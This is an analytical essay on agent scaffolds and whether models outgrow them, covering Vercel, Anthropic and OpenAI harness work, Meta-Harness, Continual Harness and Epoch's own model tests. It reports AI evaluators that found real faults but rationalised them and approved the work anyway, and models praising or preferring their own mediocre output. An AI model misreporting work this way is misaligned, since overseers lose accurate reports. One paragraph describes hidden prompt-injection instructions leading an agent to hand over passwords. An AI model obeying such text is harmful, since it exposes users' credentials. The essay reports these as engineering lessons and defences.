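The test had only five queries, so the rise from 80 to 100 per cent comes from a single query. The old agent's average of 12 steps also looks doubtful. That average would make a total of 60 steps over five queries, but Vercel reports that the agent's worst query alone took 100 steps before it failed. The average may leave that query out.

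Both versions of the code name Claude Opus 4.5, so a newer model probably doesn't explain the improvement. The special tools had been hindering a model that no longer needed them, much as SWE-agent's developers found when they replaced it with mini-SWE-agent. But the model still needed people to document what the company's data meant. Vercel stresses that the change worked only because its data files were already clear and well documented, and warns that a team with messy files would "just get faster bad queries."

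### Memory, tools and permissions

Training can improve how a model uses files, though it can't give the model access to a file that someone creates next week. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* compares the notes that different Claude models saved while playing Pokémon, a video game about catching and training creatures. An earlier model wrote at some length that a caterpillar called Weedle is poisonous. After the same number of steps, Opus 4.6 had ten files sorted into folders. One file listed lessons from its own failures, such as the bag's 20-item limit. Opus 4.6 had also won three of the game's badges, which mark progress.

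Anthropic expects Claude to keep needing a lasting record of events outside its context window and a *sandbox*, an isolated place to run code. *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a design that puts both behind fixed interfaces so that engineers can replace the rest of the scaffold as models change. The design leaves open how the scaffold will choose what to put in the context window, because nobody can predict what future models will need there.

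Permissions may matter more as models improve. In Anthropic's earlier design, the code that Claude wrote ran in the same sandbox that held the passwords for outside services. An attacker could hide instructions in a web page or document, and if Claude followed them, it could hand over the passwords. Engineers often limit what each password allows, but this assumes the model can't do much harm with a limited password, and that assumption gets weaker as models get more capable. Anthropic therefore moved the passwords out of the sandbox, and a separate program now uses them on Claude's behalf. Restrictions like this one are not evidence that a model lacks an ability.

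### Harness engineering and what only the user knows

While some teams were removing scaffolding, others were making it their main job to build it. In *Harness engineering* (2026), Lopopolo, an engineer at OpenAI, describes a product with about a million lines of code, none written by hand. Three engineers, later seven, directed Codex for five months and merged about 1,500 sets of changes. Lopopolo estimates that this took a tenth of the time it would have taken to write the code by hand, though nobody built the product that way for comparison.

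Progress was slow at first, which Lopopolo blames on the agent's surroundings rather than the agent. When Codex failed, the engineers asked what it was missing and had Codex build that. They let it operate the application in a browser and read the logs so it could reproduce faults and confirm repairs. They also moved decisions from chat threads into files, because Codex couldn't learn about them any other way. A single long instruction manual didn't work because it crowded the task out of the context window and soon went out of date. The team replaced it with a guide of about 100 lines that points to more detailed documents.

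Most of this gives Codex access or tells it what the team wants, which a new human colleague would need too, but some of it makes up for a weakness. Codex copied poor patterns from the existing code, and the team spent every Friday cleaning up until it wrote its preferences down as rules and had agents find and fix violations. By the end, Codex could take a new feature from a single prompt to finished code, but Lopopolo warns against expecting this elsewhere without a similar investment. Supporters of the barrier position can fairly cite that warning, because people had spent months adapting the scaffold to one project.

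*Harness Engineering*, an article on the software developer Martin Fowler's website, argues that a good harness should direct human input to where it matters most and need not try to eliminate it. This seems to be happening with goals and standards. A better model can guess more of what a user probably wants, ask when it is unsure, and read the documents that companies now write for it, but it can't guess a preference that the user hasn't formed yet.

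### Who checks the work?

A model can check its own work, and training should make it better at this, but it was still a weak point in early 2026. The Anthropic engineer found that agents praised their own work even when it was plainly mediocre. A separate evaluator, also Claude, helped, but in early runs it found real faults, then rationalised them and approved the application anyway. The engineer read the evaluator's logs for judgements that seemed wrong and revised its prompt over several rounds until its grading was reasonable. Making a separate evaluator sceptical was easier than making the generator critical of its own code.

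Checks that don't depend on a model's judgment stay useful for longer. A test that runs the program, or software that verifies each step of a proof, helps a strong model as much as a weak one. A model can also use these checks to improve its own scaffold, by finding out which changes helped.

### Meta-Harness

Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Harness*, automated the work of a harness engineer. They fixed a model M and searched for the scaffold H that gives it the highest average score:

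H* = arg max_H E[r(τ, x)]

Here x is a task, τ is the record of what M does on x inside H, and r is the score. The search is iterative.

1. A programming agent (Claude Code with Opus 4.6) reads the code, scores and full records of every scaffold tried so far.
2. It works out why they failed and writes new ones, each a single Python program.
3. The system runs M in the new scaffolds on a set of search tasks, and saves the results for the next round.

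A typical search tries about 60 scaffolds in 20 rounds and takes a few hours. The agent never sees the results on the final test. When there are two goals, such as high accuracy and a short prompt, the search keeps every scaffold that no other beats on both.

The full records were essential. On a text classification problem, the best scaffold reached 56.7 per cent on the search tasks when the agent could read the full records, 41.3 per cent when it saw only code and scores, and 38.7 per cent when it saw code, scores and model-written summaries.

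On the final test for that problem, an open OpenAI model scored 48.6 per cent with the scaffold found by the search and 40.9 with the best human-designed one. The search's scaffold scored 16 points higher than the human design on predicting criminal charges from case descriptions and 9 points higher on predicting diseases from symptoms, but 2 points lower on a chemistry task. Lee and colleagues then tried the same scaffold on nine datasets not used in the search. It averaged 73.1 per cent, compared with 70.2 for the human design and 67.0 for the model with no examples. The scaffold still did better on the new datasets, but its lead over the human design shrank from 7.7 points to 2.9.

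Another search produced a scaffold that looks up similar solved problems before the model attempts an olympiad mathematics question. It raised accuracy on 200 new problems by an average of 4.7 points across five models. Lee and colleagues call all five models unseen, although they had used one to choose the scaffold. Leaving that model out raises the average gain to about 5.1 points, so including it did not inflate the result. A standard keyword search alone gave 3.4 of the 4.7 points.

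The result on Terminal-Bench 2.0 is much weaker evidence, because Lee and colleagues searched for the scaffold and tested it on the same 89 tasks. They checked it for copied answers, but a scaffold can overfit a benchmark without containing any. With Opus 4.6, the new scaffold scored 76.4 per cent and the human-designed one the search started from scored 74.7, a difference of about one and a half tasks.

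### Continual Harness

Meta-Harness can restart a task any number of times. In *Continual Harness*, Karten, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a model rebuild its scaffold partway through a single game of Pokémon. In their earlier project, people watched Google's Gemini play and repaired its scaffold by hand. Gemini finished its first Pokémon game in May 2025. In later games, they gave the model tools for writing its own helpers, and it used them throughout.

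Continual Harness has the model repair its own scaffold, without a human. The model starts with an image of the screen, a text map of the visible area and the buttons. At regular intervals, another call to the same model, the Refiner, reads the recent play and looks for problems such as walking in circles. It then edits the prompt, the saved programs (called skills), the specialised sub-agents and the memory, and play continues from the same point. Karten and colleagues score a run by how many button presses it needs to reach set points in the game.

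In Pokémon Emerald, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached every milestone at a median cost of $130 with Continual Harness, in which the model writes its own scaffold. With a plain scaffold, it reached 98 per cent of them for $215. Continual Harness closed most of the gap in button presses between the plain scaffold and one hand-built by an expert, but it was still worse than the expert scaffold at battles and dialogue-heavy parts of the game. The smaller Gemini Flash gained little, and its results varied a lot. The smallest model, Flash-Lite, fell from 20 per cent of the milestones to between 3 and 13 per cent. Self-written scaffolds therefore seem to help strong models more than weak ones, whereas a scaffold that makes up for weaknesses would be expected to help weak models more.

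Even a strong model can get stuck because of tools and notes it wrote itself. In one of the earlier games, Gemini wrote a tool for choosing a destination from a menu and saved a note to trust the tool's output. But its requests to run the tool were in the wrong format, and it stayed stuck for 1,003 turns, or about three and a half hours.

A later post by Karten, also called *Continual Harness*, reports a test on the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 20.54 per cent for $774 in Continual Harness, and 8.25 per cent for $5,674 in Hermes, another scaffold that can save skills. Hermes completed more levels, 70 against 64, but it used about 15 times as many actions as a person on those levels, while Continual Harness used about one and a half times as many. The difference came largely from reusing saved skills, which produced 62 per cent of the actions in Continual Harness. In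 Hermes, the model kept writing similar programs from scratch and almost never saved one.

### Does a self-built scaffold count against generality?

Lehmann and Vahdati's standard depends on who adapts the scaffold to a new task. When Gemini works out a game's rules and saves a program for using them, Gemini has done the adapting, so by this standard the scaffold's contents should count as part of what the model achieved.

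This argument works only if the model that built the scaffold also uses it. In the Meta-Harness tests on text classification and mathematics, Opus 4.6 wrote the scaffolds and weaker models ran in them, so those results are better evidence of Opus's generality than of theirs. According to *Harnesses That Improve Themselves*, a capable programming agent can repair its own scaffold, but a small or specialised model needs an outside agent to do so. *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* (2026) distinguishes the ability to write useful updates from the ability to benefit from them. *Harness Self-Evolution*, a summary of that work, reports that neither ability reliably correlates with the other or with a model's initial performance on the tasks.

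People also still supply the process of improvement. They wrote the Refiner's instructions, and before the ARC-AGI-3 test they set it to run after each completed level or lost game as well. These changes gave the system general advice about games, though no solutions to specific ones. Meta-Harness needed 250 mathematics problems with known answers for its search, and people rarely have a comparable set for an unfamiliar job.

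Models could do some of this scaffold-building themselves. *Self-Harness* (2026) had models propose changes to their own scaffolds after studying records of their runs, and scores rose in all nine combinations of model and benchmark. The changes were small and the benchmarks were fixed. Held-out tasks also helped determine which changes were accepted, so they were not a completely fresh test. *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) went further by training a model with 8 billion weights both to solve tasks and to edit its scaffold. On the text classification problem from Meta-Harness, it did about as well without a stronger model's help. If that result extends to harder work, scaffold-building will become another skill that developers train into models, and the need for a scaffold will be weak evidence of how general a model is.

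### Forecasts

In a September 2022 interview, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, predicted that people would no longer be doing prompt engineering in five years, or by September 2027. He meant searching for a magic word that changes the result, and he expected the quality of the user's ideas to keep mattering. In that narrow sense, his forecast looks mostly right so far, since resets, sprints and tricks of wording have lost much of their value. But prompting more broadly has become a larger part of the job. Lopopolo's team, for example, worked almost entirely by writing prompts.

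Many arguments for the bridge position go back to "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Rich Sutton. Sutton used examples from chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision to argue that researchers keep building their own knowledge into AI systems, which helps for a while and then holds back progress. He argued that general methods that can use more computation eventually win. Vercel's 17 tools are a small example of this pattern. But the lesson doesn't apply to passwords or refund rules, because a model can't work them out with more computation. "The Bitter Lesson" also names both search and learning as methods that win in the end, and Meta-Harness is a search over scaffolds. The essay is therefore a better argument against designing scaffolds by hand than against having them.

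In the 2024 essay series "Situational Awareness", Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI, argued that models were "hobbled", for example by having to answer at once and without tools. He thought that "unhobbling" them through chain of thought, scaffolds, longer context and training would release abilities they already had. By about 2027, he expected companies to be able to hire something like a remote worker, which would need so little integration that many businesses would skip the awkward intermediate systems. Reasoning models and agents largely match his description. OpenAI's million-line project matches it less well, because its engineers had to do months of integration work.

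Zhang (2026) expects the opposite in *Language Models will be Scaffolds*. He writes that for years it made sense to assume that a bigger or better-trained network would beat any clever program around it. He thinks networks are now so good that people use only a fraction of their abilities, and that better programs will get more out of them. His own example is the *recursive language model*, a scaffold that lets a model write code to examine a very long text and call the model again on parts of it. Zhang points out that "language model" once meant any probabilistic function from text to text. A network with such a scaffold fits that definition, so a future product sold as a model could include a scaffold.

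The disagreement is partly over what counts as a scaffold. If the developer ships the scaffold inside the model, users will see no scaffold, and both camps can say they were right. The substantive claim is that a general program that calls a model repeatedly will keep beating a single long run of the same model. Zhang wants to train models to work inside such programs, and few supporters of the bridge position would object to that. Gundlach and colleagues also expect scaffolds to remain important, but they have no trend data to support this.

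### The Riemann proof

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. According to Harrison Dupré's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (2026), the proof would fill more than 250,000 pages. People could trust it without reading every page because it was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

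The goal required no private knowledge, since textbooks state the Riemann hypothesis, and software did the checking. Levent Alpöge contributed direction. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge's account of guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

An attempt from that August gives a rough idea of how much direction may have helped. Asked about the Riemann hypothesis, Claude instead raised the minimum share of the zeta function's zeros known to lie where Riemann said they all do, to 67.2 per cent. Scientific American reports that Claude tried 650 ideas that failed and had 60 copies of itself check its work. The mathematician James Maynard saw no way to prove the hypothesis itself with those methods. Claude offered to write up the result and recommended that a human number theorist check it, and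 Anthropic had Alpöge and a colleague do so.

Claude could therefore organise a long search with little help, but it reached the larger goal only when a specialist helped choose the approach. We can't attribute the whole difference to Alpöge, because Claude may also have improved in those three months. Running the same model on the same problem without a mathematician would show whether the guidance was necessary or just saved time.

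### Epoch AI's own work

Most jobs have no automatic checker like Lean. When the research group Epoch AI tests models on tasks its own staff do, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, people therefore grade the results by the standard they would apply to a colleague. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* that these tasks require a model to gather context and use tools, as real work does. In October the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65 per cent.

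In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) repeated the exercise in November with six models. Fable 5.2 averaged about 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results. No model met the standard for an employee on any task, but two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stopped at their first attempt and had trouble picking out the most important findings. A scaffold could require a second attempt, and training might later make that unnecessary. Picking out important findings is harder to classify because it depends partly on what Epoch's readers care about, which its staff know from experience and may never have written down. The models also preferred their own output to better work by people, the same fault the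 Anthropic engineer had found in March. This is a problem for any scaffold that relies on a model to judge its own improvements. In November 2026, a person still had to judge whether the results of this kind of work were good enough.
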